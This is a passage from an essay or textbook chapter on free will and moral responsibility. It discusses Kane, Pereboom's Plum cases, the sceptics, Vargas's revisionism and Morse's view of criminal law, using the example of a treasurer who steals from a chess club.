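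However, the husband's case does not show how the businesswoman could be responsible for which choice she makes. If the table had survived the blow, we would think almost as badly of him, because he was trying to break it either way. The businesswoman makes both efforts on every replay, and only the effort that succeeds varies. To blame her for walking on and praise her for stopping, we need to find her responsible for that difference. *Wanting, Willing, Trying and Kane's Theory of Free Will* finds a related weakness. Kane sometimes relies on her *wanting* both outcomes and sometimes on her *trying* to bring about both, and his answers to critics of the double trying do not succeed.

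Kane admits that the choice is still partly arbitrary, because the agent's earlier reasons did not settle it. He compares the agent to a novelist who has not yet developed a heroine enough to know what she will do in a crisis. The novelist's decision fits the story so far, though the story does not require it. People who form themselves both write their stories and are characters in them. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Fiorello (2025) develops the idea of self-forming actions alongside a narrative theory of personal identity, aiming to answer the objection from luck.

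The novelist already has tastes and a sense of what makes a good plot, which limits an otherwise attractive comparison. At her first self-forming action, the businesswoman was a child torn between two motives, neither of which she had chosen. Kane's condition does not require her to answer for them, because neither was sufficient to produce the choice, but Strawson's argument does. Neil Levy, another sceptic, thinks that acts expressing our endowments are subject to the luck of having them, while acts that go beyond our endowments are subject to the luck of the moment, such as our mood or what crosses our mind. He says that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Kane has perhaps shown that a person's past need not have fixed what she became, which would give her a part in shaping herself but not the kind of authorship that Strawson says we lack.

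The greedy treasurer may not have even that much. She never hesitated over the theft, so Kane must find an earlier choice that she did hesitate over and that helped make her greedy.

### Plum, White and the neuroscientists

A compatibilist can refuse the demand for ultimate authorship. Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* is meant to make this refusal hard to sustain. In each case a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and only the origin of his decision varies. Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for moral responsibility: he acts on desires he approves of, his reasoning responds to reasons, he can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him.

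- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons egoistically, with the intended result that he decides to kill White in his present circumstances.
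- **Case 3.** Nobody has tampered with Plum's brain. The training practices of his community made him reason in the same way, before he was old enough to resist or change them.
- **Case 4.** Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead him, through the same egoistic reasoning, to the same decision.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum does not basically deserve blame in Case 1. He challenges the compatibilist to find a difference between any two neighbouring cases that would make Plum deserve blame in one but not the other. If there is none, Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4 either, and neither does anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control ultimately produce his actions in all four cases.

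The last two cases roughly correspond to the two greedy treasurers. The argument is a challenge for anyone who hesitates over the abusive childhood but not over plain greed.

Defenders of *soft-line* replies accept that Plum is not responsible in the early cases and look for a relevant difference between those cases and ordinary determinism, which Pereboom says does not exist. An obvious candidate is that the neuroscientists intend the murder, whereas the laws of nature intend nothing. That makes the neuroscientists blameworthy, but it is less clear that it excuses Plum, who would have had no more control if a faulty machine had produced the same brain states by accident. Newer versions of the argument leave out the manipulators.

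Another candidate is that the button in Case 1 cuts Plum off from his past. Fischer and Ravizza say that people must take responsibility for the process that moves them, and they can point out that Plum has never done so for a process that began a moment ago. This seems right, but it works much less well against Case 2, where Plum has reasoned the same way all his life and may long ago have accepted that way of reasoning as his own. If a compatibilist names a condition that Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can rewrite the case so that Plum meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a soft-line reply needs a condition that manipulated people cannot meet even in principle but people in a deterministic world can.

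The *hard-line* reply, which Michael McKenna defends, accepts that the four cases are alike and holds that Plum can be responsible in all of them. It reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from Case 4. A compatibilist who sees no reason to excuse the ordinary murderer in that case, and finds no relevant difference between it and the others, should conclude that the manipulated Plum is also to blame. Many people find this verdict incredible in Case 1. The compatibilist can say that Case 1 is a strange story about invented technology and a bad place to start, but the verdict is not much easier to accept in Case 2.

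Which direction is more persuasive depends on which response to a wrongdoer we have in mind. Suppose White's sister meets the Plum of Case 2, who planned the murder, knew it was wrong and would have called it off if he had expected the police. She could sensibly demand that he explain himself, and it would be odd to tell her that she had confused him with a puppet. But if the all-knowing judge of the dead proposed to make him suffer, it would matter a great deal that someone else had designed him to commit the crime. Pereboom's argument is most convincing against basic desert, which is all he means to refute.

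### What the sceptics keep

Pereboom calls his position *hard incompatibilism*. He thinks we lack basic desert if determinism is true. He also thinks undetermined events in the brain would not give it to us, because they would leave the person unable to settle what happens. He allows that people might have the necessary control if they could cause their choices as agents, not just through the events inside them, but argues that such causation does not fit our best physics.

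Attributability and answerability are compatible with this denial. The members can still ask the treasurer to justify the theft, and if she answers badly, they may urge her to think about what the theft reveals about her. These demands serve the forward-looking aims that sceptics accept, and do not assume that she deserves to feel bad. Sceptics would likewise limit courts to measures that serve such aims and do not assume that offenders deserve to suffer.

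Resentment is harder for sceptics to keep, because they think that expressing it usually involves believing that its target deserves it. In *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, an online symposium on Bruce Waller's book of that name, Gregg Caruso admits that he would probably feel resentment if someone seriously wronged his wife and daughter. He distinguishes such immediate reactions from the considered ones that guide policy, and thinks we can refuse to treat anger as a justification for harming people even when we cannot help feeling it. He would rather tell a wrongdoer that he was hurt, shocked or disappointed.

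Saul Smilansky doubts that this is enough. If the treasurer shrugs off the members' disappointment, a consistent sceptic cannot then blame her. He thinks gratitude would suffer too. People who have made great sacrifices for others want recognition for choosing to make them, and on the sceptics' view nobody deserves it. But the members could still remove the treasurer from office, recover the money and stop inviting her to dinner. They could no longer think that she deserved this, and those who have helped the club could no longer think that they deserved its thanks. Smilansky's objection is stronger for gratitude, because few people want to be thanked merely to encourage them.

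### Waller: free will without moral responsibility

Caruso thinks we should give up free will along with basic desert. Waller rejects moral responsibility at least as firmly but wants to keep free will, which he argues existed long before philosophers or even human beings. On his account, it combines the open alternatives that libertarians emphasise with the control that compatibilists emphasise. An animal has free will if it can tell its options apart and vary its behaviour as conditions change. He thinks philosophers distorted the idea when they tried to make it support just deserts, which would require a "godlike power" to make ourselves from scratch.

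Waller also allows for what he calls *take-charge responsibility*. The treasurer can take charge of repaying the club and of running her own life, and she may value doing so, but it does not follow that she deserves blame if she fails. If someone takes charge of a conference and lets it collapse through laziness, Waller would say that her laziness is as much a product of things beyond her control as a snowstorm would have been.

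Caruso objects that nobody doubted that people have the abilities Waller describes. The question, he says, was whether those abilities are enough to make anyone deserve blame, and he and Waller agree on the answer. He thinks free will loses its philosophical and practical importance without the connection to blame. Waller calls their differences small, and by Chalmers's test most of their dispute is verbal, since each would accept the other's description of what people can do and what they deserve. But Caruso overstates his case. A caged animal and a man who cannot stop gambling both lack something that matters to them, and it would matter just as much if nobody had ever blamed anyone. Waller's position at least shows that someone can value freedom for reasons unrelated to desert.

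### Smilansky: both sides are partly right

Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, assumes that nobody has the free will that libertarians believe in. He points out that compatibilists and sceptics largely agree about the facts. Both think that people deliberate and choose, and that some have more self-control than others. They disagree about how demanding the standard for responsibility should be, and Smilansky sees no reason to use only one standard.

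The low bar reflects real differences. A woman whom therapy frees from a compulsion to wash her hands every few minutes has gained something important, even if every step of her recovery was determined. It would be monstrous to punish a baby for waking his parents at night to demand milk, but fair to tell off a seventeen-year-old for doing the same. Smilansky thinks respect for people requires us to take such differences seriously and to treat competent adults as answerable for their choices.

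Smilansky asks us to imagine a man who spends the best years of his life in a terrible prison for a serious crime. The man was sane, thought the crime over beforehand and has no excuse that a compatibilist would accept. His case is very different from that of an innocent man framed by the police. Yet given what formed him, he was always going to commit the crime and suffer for it, and Smilansky thinks this is a deep injustice. Smilansky's *compatibility dualism* holds that both judgments are correct, so we should go on holding people responsible but judge them less harshly.

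Smilansky blames the neglect of this position partly on the assumption that the question must have a single answer, and partly on Pereboom's definition of basic desert, which encourages us to accept or reject desert as a whole. He thinks that even though a woman who has done all she could for others didn't create herself, she can deserve praise for what she did, regardless of whether the praise does any good. He thinks requiring self-creation for desert is a kind of perfectionism.

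We can consistently have a reason to blame someone and also a reason to go easy on her, so critics are unfair to accuse Smilansky of double-think. A better complaint is that he doesn't say how to weigh the two. He expects us to "muddle along", which may be good advice for the chess club but gives little help to a judge choosing between a sentence of two years and one of six. He also believes that the arrangement needs support from people's illusions about free will, so even he doubts that we could live comfortably if we were fully aware of both judgments.

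### Whether accountability needs ultimate authorship

Strawson grants that ordinary adults are, in an important sense, fully responsible for what they do, although they did not make themselves. He denies that responsibility in this sense could ever make punishment just without qualification. When his imagined opponent insists that it could, he says they may have reached the end of argument.

Strawson compares the idea of ultimate authorship to that of a round square, which invites the objection that the demand for it refutes itself, since it seems unreasonable to hold people to a standard that no possible being could meet. Some treatment is unfair in every possible world, however, such as punishing a daughter because her father was a thief. Sceptics can reply that making people suffer for its own sake is unfair in the same way.

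The members want the treasurer to return the money, explain herself and apologise. They are entitled to this because she knowingly took what was theirs and can understand their complaint. Even if ultimate authorship were possible and she had created herself out of nothing, they would be entitled to no more. Their resentment would seem no more justified either, at least so far as it responds to her contempt for them. For these parts of accountability, the demand for ultimate authorship is optional, and the only reason the Basic Argument gives for adopting it is the intuition in its second step.

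Things are different if the members want her to suffer simply because she deserves it. She may ask why she should suffer and the club's honest secretary should not. They can answer that she stole and the secretary did not. If she asks why only she stole, they will mention her greed, and if she asks where the greed came from, they will eventually have to mention things that neither woman chose. A retributivist can reply that the theft is enough, and nothing in the Basic Argument proves him wrong. But he wants to harm her when it will do no good, so he owes her a better justification than the members do when they ask for their £5,000. He cannot give it by repeating that she stole.

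This would also explain why people hesitate over the treasurer who grew up with beatings and hunger. They doubt whether anyone should want to make a life like hers worse, though hardly anyone thinks her childhood entitles her to keep the money.

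## Vargas: changing the idea of responsibility

Manuel Vargas defends *revisionism*, the view that the ordinary idea of responsibility is partly mistaken, and that we should change it and go on holding one another responsible. Members of the chess club who want the treasurer to suffer simply because she deserves it are relying on an idea that is hard to defend. A sceptic would advise them to give it up, but Vargas thinks they can repair it.

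Vargas therefore disagrees both with people who dismiss the free will problem and with people who hope to solve it. Schlick thought the problem came from a confusion about words, whereas Vargas thinks it comes from beliefs people really hold. Most libertarians and compatibilists try to show that people have the kind of free will they believe in. Vargas thinks some of those beliefs are false and we can do without them.

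### What people believe and what they should believe

Vargas separates the *diagnostic* question of what people now think about responsibility from the *prescriptive* question of what they ought to think about it. Schlick and Campbell treated these as one question.

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Vargas answers the diagnostic question partly in Campbell's favour. He thinks people have some compatibilist intuitions, but also tend to think that a blameworthy person must have had alternatives of a kind that determinism would rule out. Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, mentions that people also seem to think both that responsibility requires ultimate control and that it doesn't. No theory can fit all these conflicting intuitions, so a compatibilist who claims only to describe ordinary thought will get part of it wrong.

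A libertarian theory might fit the incompatibilist intuitions better, but Vargas thinks we have no good reason to believe one. In his view, we need some positive reason to think that people have the powers libertarians describe, not just known facts that leave room for them. Kane's theory, for example, requires chance events of the right kind in the right places in the brain. In *Revisionism about Free Will*, Vargas (2009) also objects on moral grounds to relying on libertarianism given the present evidence. If we would punish a thief only because she made an undetermined choice, we ought to have evidence that she made one.

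Sceptics agree with much of this and conclude that nobody is responsible, but Vargas thinks they do so too quickly. People once believed that water was one of a few basic substances. When chemists found that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, people changed their idea of water and did not decide that it didn't exist. In another of his examples, Friedrich believes that God's commands make acts right or wrong, then loses his faith. He could decide that nothing is wrong, or that he had misunderstood what makes acts wrong.

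These examples show that we can sometimes correct an idea instead of abandoning it. But chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, and the examples don't show that responsibility is more like water than phlogiston. Vargas has since explained that he meant the first half of his book to show only that revision is possible. His argument that revision is better than scepticism depends on the theory of praise and blame in the second half.

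### Whether he has changed the subject

Michael McKenna objects that chemists could discover what water was by examining it, but responsibility seems to be nothing apart from our concept of it. If so, someone who changes the concept is no longer talking about responsibility. Derk Pereboom allows that we might revise our conception of responsibility, but asks whether the new conception would be close enough to the old one to settle questions about blame and punishment.

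Vargas answers by starting from how people use the concept of responsibility. They use it to organise and justify treating one another differently, and above all to decide who deserves praise or blame. A revised concept must still serve these purposes. McCormick (2013), in *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, thinks this answers the objection, because Vargas's critics describe the concept's role in the same way. They may all be wrong about responsibility, but Vargas is no more likely than they are to be discussing something else. Even if the revised concept were a different one, she thinks the remaining dispute would be about terminology, and Vargas could ask his critics why anyone should care about the original.

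This reply works if the concept's role is to sort people into those who deserve blame and those who don't. Some people also use the concept to justify a wrongdoer's suffering when it does no good, and a revised concept may not be able to do that. A retributivist could then answer Vargas's question by saying he cares about the original concept because it justified punishment as repayment.

### Practices that make better agents

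Vargas thinks P. F. Strawson described blame largely correctly but never justified it. He imagines Jealous Dave, who feels jealous whenever his wife sees her male friends and tries to limit the time she spends with them. Dave may be unable to stop feeling jealous, but he can still sensibly ask whether his behaviour is justified. In the same way, Vargas thinks we can ask what justifies our practice of resenting people even if we could never give it up. A follower of Strawson could reply that Dave questions only his own jealousy, and that we too may question particular cases of resentment without questioning the whole practice.

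Vargas's own justification is the *agency cultivation model*. He argues that praise and blame help people become agents who notice moral considerations and act on them, and that this kind of agency is valuable. Children may at first share their toys only because adults scold them when they don't. Over time many of them *internalise* the norm, meaning they follow it even when they expect no reward or punishment. The club's secretary may have learned honesty this way. She now leaves the money alone without thinking about audits.

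Vargas's theory resembles those of Schlick and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Jefferson (2018), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, recalls Smart's example of two boys who have neglected their homework. Threats can make the lazy boy work but not the stupid one, so it makes sense to hold only the lazy boy responsible. Smart justified blame by how it improves the behaviour of the person blamed, whereas Vargas justifies the whole system of norms, attitudes and judgments by how it leads people, over time, to care about moral considerations. For Vargas, a particular act of blame can therefore be appropriate even if it improves nobody.

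A football referee awards a penalty because a defender handled the ball. The rule exists because it makes the game better, but the referee doesn't ask whether this penalty will improve this match. Likewise, the members blame the treasurer for what she did and knew, without calculating what blame will achieve. This helps Vargas account for blaming the dead, which was difficult for Schlick. In 1987, a French court convicted Klaus Barbie, the Gestapo officer known as the Butcher of Lyon, more than forty years after his crimes. Most people who condemn him are not trying to reform him. Vargas can accept their indignation as long as such attitudes generally help people learn to respond to moral considerations.

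Vargas also tries to keep his account acceptable to non-consequentialists. He calls it *modular*, meaning that people can combine it with different theories of right and wrong. Even if resenting a thief's children would deter theft, someone who accepts his account can still forbid that resentment because they think it unjust to blame the innocent.

### A capacity that varies with the setting

For Vargas, "free will" is a term of art for the capacity that distinguishes responsible agents. Such agents also need ordinary abilities, like making plans and foreseeing consequences. The special capacity has two parts:

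- **Detection.** The person notices the relevant moral considerations, or would notice them in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations.
- **Self-governance.** She is motivated by those considerations to act as they recommend, or in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations she would notice them, acquire the motivation and act on it.

The greedy treasurer noticed that the money belonged to other people but didn't act on that fact. She still had free will if she would have acted on it in enough similar situations. Vargas imagines an ideal, fully informed observer deciding how similar the situations must be, and how many are enough, by choosing the standard that would best cultivate responsive agents. If only identical situations counted and determinism were true, nobody who did wrong would have had free will, and we would lose the benefits of blame. If acting on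 the fact in a single situation were enough, everyone would have free will.

The second limit distinguishes Vargas's view from Fischer's, on which one such situation is enough. Vargas can say that one is too few, and that the gambler who would have stopped only for a bomb therefore lacked the capacity.

He also holds that this capacity varies with a person's circumstances, a view he calls *circumstantialism*. In one experiment he cites, women did much worse on a mathematics test when a stereotype about women was active and the researchers presented the test as a measure of native ability. He infers that people's sensitivity to moral considerations may also depend on their surroundings. The same person may be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another, so a society that wants responsible people has to look after its *moral ecology*, his term for the circumstances that help people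 act well.

These terms make the childhood version of the treasurer's story easier to discuss. If years of losing whatever she did not grab left her unable to respond to other people's claims when she saw something she wanted, she may lack free will in that setting. If the beatings and hunger did not do that, she is as responsible as the plainly greedy treasurer, but her surroundings did much less to cultivate her agency.

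Holroyd tests the view on Alfred, who draws up an all-white, all-male shortlist for a job because of biases he doesn't know he has. According to Holroyd, Vargas holds that people in our present circumstances are not responsible for such acts, because too few of them know about implicit bias or how to reduce its effects, and blame may provoke hostility. Holroyd prefers the view of Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, on which people also count as responsive if others' expectations can make them notice new reasons. They compare this to an immune system, which can fight familiar diseases and also learn to resist new ones.

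Some evidence supports Holroyd. In one study she cites, confronting people about biased behaviour made them express less bias later. In another, blame neither increased implicit bias nor reduced it more than a neutral conversation did, but the people blamed expressed stronger intentions to change. If such results hold generally, they count against Vargas's verdict on Alfred more than against his theory. He sets the standard by what cultivates good agency, so he could lower it to include Alfred.

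### Harland: a whistle on an engine

That flexibility is part of what troubles Harland, who argues that Vargas has renamed the old moral influence theory without improving it, and that free will plays no role in Vargas's account.

Harland imagines Fred, a child with racist impulses. His parents confiscate his tablet, his teacher isolates him and other children are not allowed to play with him. Eventually he comes to detest his own prejudice, but he can give no reason for racial equality beyond "They just should!" A few years among bigots might have taught him the opposite. Harland thinks Vargas must count Fred as a model of moral agency, since he reliably acts well without expecting a reward. Vargas would also have to count toddlers who comfort a crying child as moral agents, and even rats, which will free a caged companion. He would then face the same problem that Schlick had with the dog.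 Vargas could demand more reflection, but then he would have less reason to believe that praise and blame produce the agency he values.

Vargas can exclude Fred by counting situations in which Fred's neighbours are bigots. Fred would then fail in too many of the relevant situations, because he responds to his neighbours and not to the wrongness of racism. But many decent adults also owe their decency to the people around them. The more independence Vargas requires, the more evidence he needs that blame encourages it, and some blame surely encourages conformity. Harland's dilemma is a serious problem for Vargas's optimism about our actual practices.

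Harland's objection about free will is more ingenious. Suppose a teacher who accepts the theory wants to know whether a boisterous boy had the capacity to stop disrupting her class. She must first decide which similar situations count and in how many of them he would have to behave well. To decide that, she has to know whether blaming boys like him is generally a good policy. But once she knows that, she can blame him without thinking about other possible situations, so free will plays no part in justifying the blame.

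This shows that usefulness sets the standard, but the standard can still matter when we judge a particular person. A council may choose a speed limit by asking which limit would prevent the most accidents, but the police still have to measure a driver's speed to find out whether she broke it. Similarly, a policy of blaming people "like" this boy is incomplete until someone says in what respect they must be like him. The ability to respond to a reproach or a rule is an obvious candidate, and the teacher can then ask whether the boy has that ability.

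Harland is right that Vargas reverses the usual order of explanation. People usually think a wrongdoer is a fair target of blame because she had free will. Vargas thinks that how much self-control counts as free will depends partly on what makes blame worthwhile. He presents his account as a way to preserve the thought that a blameworthy person could have done otherwise, but most people who think so would be surprised to learn that whether she could have depends partly on the usefulness of blame.

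### McGeer: two accounts that can come apart

McGeer accepts much of Vargas's theory but objects that he treats what justifies blame as conceptually independent of what makes someone a responsible agent. On his view, someone could then be an appropriate target of blame without being a responsible agent. Vargas denies that psychopathic killers are blameworthy, since they are largely insensitive to moral considerations and to other people's disapproval. Yet the most effective system of norms overall might be one in which people blame psychopaths too, because simple norms are easier to learn.

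Vargas tries to narrow this gap by adjusting the standard for the capacity until it picks out roughly the people whom it is worthwhile to blame. He admits that a justification of the whole system allows some misplaced blame if the benefits are large enough, but other moral principles can forbid the worst of it. McGeer would close the gap by tying the capacity more directly to the practice. On her view, being responsible is partly being someone whom other people's demands can make more responsive. Jefferson similarly defines responsible agents as those whose moral agency can develop, or survive, through our holding them responsible. She accepts that children are then partly responsible, and that people whom the practice cannot influence are not responsible at all.

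Vargas thinks McGeer's solution also has a drawback, because it would make blame a mistake in some recognisable cases where it seems apt. Suppose the treasurer understands perfectly well that she robbed her friends, but is so hardened that nothing anyone says will ever affect her. On McGeer's view, we seem to lose our reason to blame her precisely because she has become so bad. Vargas can say that she is still the kind of person for whom the norms exist. But he would have to deny this if she had lost the capacity itself, and it may be hard to tell whether a hardened offender has lost it.

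### Whether good effects can make blame deserved

The treasurer may accept that blame generally does people good and still ask why *she* deserves it. Vargas replies that the practice of blame includes norms of desert, and under those norms she deserves blame because she knowingly stole. We have reason to keep the norms because they help us become better agents. Caruso and Pereboom attribute this two-level view to Daniel Dennett as well as Vargas. They note that this kind of desert is not basic, since it is supported by the good effects of the practice.

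Vargas adds that people can think somebody deserves blame without a theory of what makes the thought true, just as they can think they ought to keep a promise without a theory of obligation. He is probably right about most everyday judgments. But retributivists like Michael Moore do have a theory. Moore holds that the good of punishment consists in giving someone what he deserves and has nothing to do with preventing crime, and Vargas cannot offer him a justification of that kind.

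McCormick doubts that Vargas has justified even the revised practice. She distinguishes three claims: that we value agency responsive to moral considerations, that it is valuable, and that we should continue any practice that promotes it. People are often wrong about what is valuable, so the first claim doesn't establish the second. McCormick argues that Vargas also cannot simply say that the value of such agency is intuitively obvious, because he distrusts intuitions as a guide to what responsibility is. He might answer that he distrusts only intuitions about responsibility, but then he should explain why our other moral intuitions are more reliable.

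The step to the third claim is harder to defend. A pill that gave thieves an overwhelming sense of their victims' suffering might cultivate responsiveness faster than blame does, but most people would object to forcing the treasurer to take it. So a practice is not justified just because it improves people. Vargas can appeal to independent principles that forbid the pill, but those principles would then explain much of why blame is fair.

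A Kantian might complain that the practice uses the treasurer merely as a means of improving others. Harland, though otherwise critical of Vargas, defends him here by arguing that the treasurer has also benefited from living among people whom praise and blame have made more honest, so the practice serves her ends too. This is a good answer for a treasurer with an ordinary past, but a weaker one for the treasurer whose parents beat and starved her, since the practice did little to protect her when she needed it.

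### Fischer, Pereboom and Vargas on one theft

In the table, the treasurer acts from plain greed and determinism is true.

| | Was she able to leave the money alone? | Does she deserve blame? | What justifies blaming her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fischer** | Perhaps not, but blame doesn't require it | Yes, because she had guidance control over the theft | What she did |
| **Pereboom** | Blame doesn't require it, but she lacked control over the sources of her act | Not in the basic sense | The protection, reform or reconciliation that blame may bring |
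| **Vargas** | Yes, if she would have left it alone in enough similar situations | Yes, under norms that we have reason to keep | What she did, under a practice that its good effects justify |

Vargas is closest to Fischer on the facts about the treasurer, and has even questioned how distinctive semicompatibilism is among forms of compatibilism. They differ mainly in that Fischer thinks our intuitions, after reflection, support the theory, whereas Vargas thinks we have to give some of them up.

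Vargas's disagreement with Pereboom shows up when blame can achieve nothing. Suppose the treasurer is dying and has confessed to one old friend, who will tell nobody. Vargas can say the friend's resentment is appropriate because it follows from norms that are good to have. Pereboom wants a forward-looking reason for this instance of blame, and may find only reasons for kindness. By Chalmers's test, this dispute is more than verbal, since they may give the friend different advice.

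They continued the argument in the second edition (2024) of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, in which four philosophers each state a position and answer the other three. Blomberg explains in a review of the book that Fischer's chapter closely follows the one he wrote for the first edition in 2007, but Vargas's differs substantially. Vargas now begins by asking what roles the thought, talk and practice of free will play in people's lives, and then looks for human abilities that can fill those roles. These are roughly the abilities that Fischer calls guidance control. Vargas counts both better agency and the long-term benefits of social cooperation among the reasons for keeping the practice. Kane has also changed his position, and now holds that a libertarian theory needs causation by both agents and events, and that neither reduces to the other.

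Vargas now identifies free will by its role from the start, so he can reply more directly to the charge that he is changing the subject. But people have used the idea of free will to excuse, comfort and condemn, and he still has to say which of these uses belong to the role and which are mistakes.

### Keeping the word

If Nichols is right that the conventions for using "free will" allow us to say either that it exists or that it doesn't, we can't decide whether to keep such words from language alone. Vargas has a practical reason for keeping "responsibility". He says we ought to abandon our standing commitments "only as a last resort", because large changes of belief unsettle other beliefs and disrupt the ways people deal with one another. Harland replies that this is sensible advice for a policymaker but no evidence that the old beliefs are true. Harland is right, but Vargas doesn't need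 such evidence, because he has already rejected the beliefs he thinks false and only has to decide what to do with the word.

Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Holroyd recommends an *ameliorative* analysis, in which we decide what we want a concept of responsibility for and adopt whichever concept serves that purpose, even if it differs greatly from the present one. Bock's *What's desert got to do with it?* (2024) goes further in one respect, arguing that we can discard the classical notions of free will and basic desert and still hold people responsible much as before.

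Sceptics such as Caruso also have a practical argument. If a judge tells the treasurer that she deserves her sentence, and means only that the sentence follows from norms that improve people, many listeners will think the judge means that her suffering is good in itself. Vargas can define "deserve" more carefully, but he cannot make everyone understand it that way. A sceptic who says that she doesn't deserve blame avoids this misunderstanding but risks another, since the members may think the sceptic means that she did nothing wrong. Which misunderstanding does more harm probably depends on the setting. In the club, it would be worse to suggest that the theft didn't matter, while in a court that can send her to prison, talk of desert is more dangerous.

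Vargas thinks we have good reason at present not to give up on responsibility, but warns that this "is not a warrant in perpetuity". If people ever found that blame mostly made them cruel or deceitful, then by his own theory they would have a reason to stop blaming one another.

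## Punishment and the law

Lawyers and psychiatrists often say that a defendant who was insane, or who acted under a threat, lacked free will. In *The Non-Problem of Free Will in Forensic Psychiatry and Psychology*, the American law professor Stephen Morse (2007) argues that they should stop, because free will is not a criterion of any legal doctrine and expert witnesses who mention it only confuse the court. He uses "free will" to mean the power to act uncaused by anything but oneself. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant had this power, and she can't win an acquittal by showing that she lacked it.

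If Morse is right, courts can decide who is guilty without taking a view on free will. It is harder to say whether they can justify punishing the guilty without doing so.

### What a court has to decide

Laws can guide only people who can understand rules and treat them as reasons. Morse infers that legal responsibility requires a *general capacity for rationality*, which courts presume most adults have. Someone who has this capacity but fails to use it is still responsible. How much of the capacity a person needs is a moral and political question, so psychiatrists can't answer it by examining the person.

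In a criminal trial the main questions are these:

- **Act.** Did the defendant move on purpose, in a reasonably clear state of mind? A sleepwalker did not.
- **Mental state.** Did she have the *mens rea*, or guilty mind, that the definition of the crime requires, such as purpose, knowledge or negligence? A man who shoots at what he takes to be a tree, and kills a person, has not committed intentional homicide.
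- **Insanity.** Under the M'Naghten test, did a mental disorder prevent her from knowing what she was doing, or from knowing that it was wrong?
- **Duress.** Did someone threaten her with death or serious injury, and would a person of reasonable firmness have given in?

A treasurer who empties the chess club's account at gunpoint acts on purpose and for a good reason. She has the defence of duress, because most people would hand over £5,000 to save their lives. She would not have this defence if the robber had only threatened to smash her car.

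The deluded treasurer also withdraws the money on purpose. But she thinks the members have begged her to, so she may lack the guilty mind that theft requires, like the man who thinks he is shooting at a tree. If so, the court should acquit her without considering insanity. Otherwise, she can plead insanity under the M'Naghten test, because her illness keeps her from knowing that she is doing wrong. In some places she would need that defence. Arizona, for example, barred nearly all expert evidence of mental disorder that defendants offered to disprove a guilty mind, and the US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006). Morse criticises much of the Court's reasoning, but notes that the judges discussed insanity and guilty minds at length without mentioning free will.

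Both greedy treasurers are guilty. Each knew that the money was not hers, could follow the rules and faced no threat. Thinking that the second woman's childhood excuses her is an example of what Morse calls the *fundamental psycholegal error*, the belief that a cause of behaviour, especially an abnormal one, is in itself an excuse. He imagines a burglar in a mildly manic state who would have stayed at home without the energy and confidence it gave him. His condition helped to cause the burglary, but he has no excuse because he could still reason. Beatings and hunger would likewise excuse the second treasurer only if they had destroyed her capacity to be guided by reasons.

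Morse takes the same view of evidence about the brain. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty in the United States for murders committed by people under 18, campaigners cited research showing that adolescent brains are not fully developed. Morse replies that behavioural studies had already shown adolescents to be more impulsive and more easily swayed by their friends, and that the brain research at most helped to explain why.

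So the law gives the usual verdicts in the cases of gunpoint, delusion and plain greed, but it does not share people's hesitation over the abused treasurer. Yet judges often take a terrible childhood into account in sentencing. On Morse's view, a judge who does so merely because the childhood helped to cause the crime makes the psycholegal error, though a judge could still be merciful to someone who had already suffered a great deal.

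### Criticism from inside and outside

Morse distinguishes two ways of criticising a practice. In an *internal critique*, the critic accepts that the practice makes sense and tries to explain or improve it. In an *external critique*, the critic holds that the practice is incoherent or unjustifiable and should be abandoned. Someone who wants courts to excuse more addicts is making an internal critique, while someone who says that determinism makes all punishment unjust is making an external one. If determinism is true, it is true of every defendant, so it can't help a jury separate the guilty from the excused.

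This is a good answer to a lawyer who appeals to determinism on behalf of one client, but Morse recognises that it does not answer the external critique. He grants that free will is a genuine metaphysical problem that no argument will settle to everyone's satisfaction. If incompatibilists are right that determinism rules out responsibility, he says, then psychiatrists and everyone else have "a massive and genuine free will problem".

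His solution is compatibilism. He argues that people had good reasons to create the practice of holding one another responsible, that it need not match any ultimate metaphysical facts, and that it is morally desirable. He concentrates on showing that the practice is consistent with determinism. Some people know right from wrong and others don't, and some face threats that most of us would give in to. These differences are real whether or not determinism is true.

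The differences Morse lists show that courts could go on sorting defendants in a deterministic world, but not that courts may punish people as they now do. A sceptic like Gregg Caruso accepts all these differences and denies only that they make anyone deserve to suffer. In *Responsibility and Mental Capacity* (2013), Morse calls compatibilism the only secure basis for criminal responsibility. But in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) he describes the metaphysical debate as being in "dialectical stalemate", which makes it odd to call compatibilism secure. Morse could rightly reply that we can't close the courts until philosophers agree, but their disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about the harshest punishments.

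Michael Moore, a retributivist and compatibilist who agrees with Morse that causes do not excuse, also thinks the internal defence is incomplete without a worked-out compatibilist moral philosophy to support it. Sartorio (2025), in *Agency and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, discusses a principle that explains why, which she finds in the work of the legal theorist Andrew Simester. Under this principle, nobody can be criminally liable for something without being morally responsible for it, which is why courts don't convict people for what they do in a seizure. If the principle is right, an argument that nobody is morally responsible is also an argument against convicting anyone.

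Some judges have also disagreed with Morse about the foundations of the law. In *United States v. Grayson* (1978), the Supreme Court called belief in "freedom of the human will" a foundation stone of the American approach to punishment. Caruso quotes the passage in his introduction to *Just Deserts* (2021), a book-length debate with Daniel Dennett. Morse thinks such judges are mistaken, because compatibilism is a sufficient foundation for the law. But if a judge imposes a harsh sentence because she thinks people have a power they lack, compatibilists need another justification for its harshness.

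### Whether psychiatrists can avoid the subject

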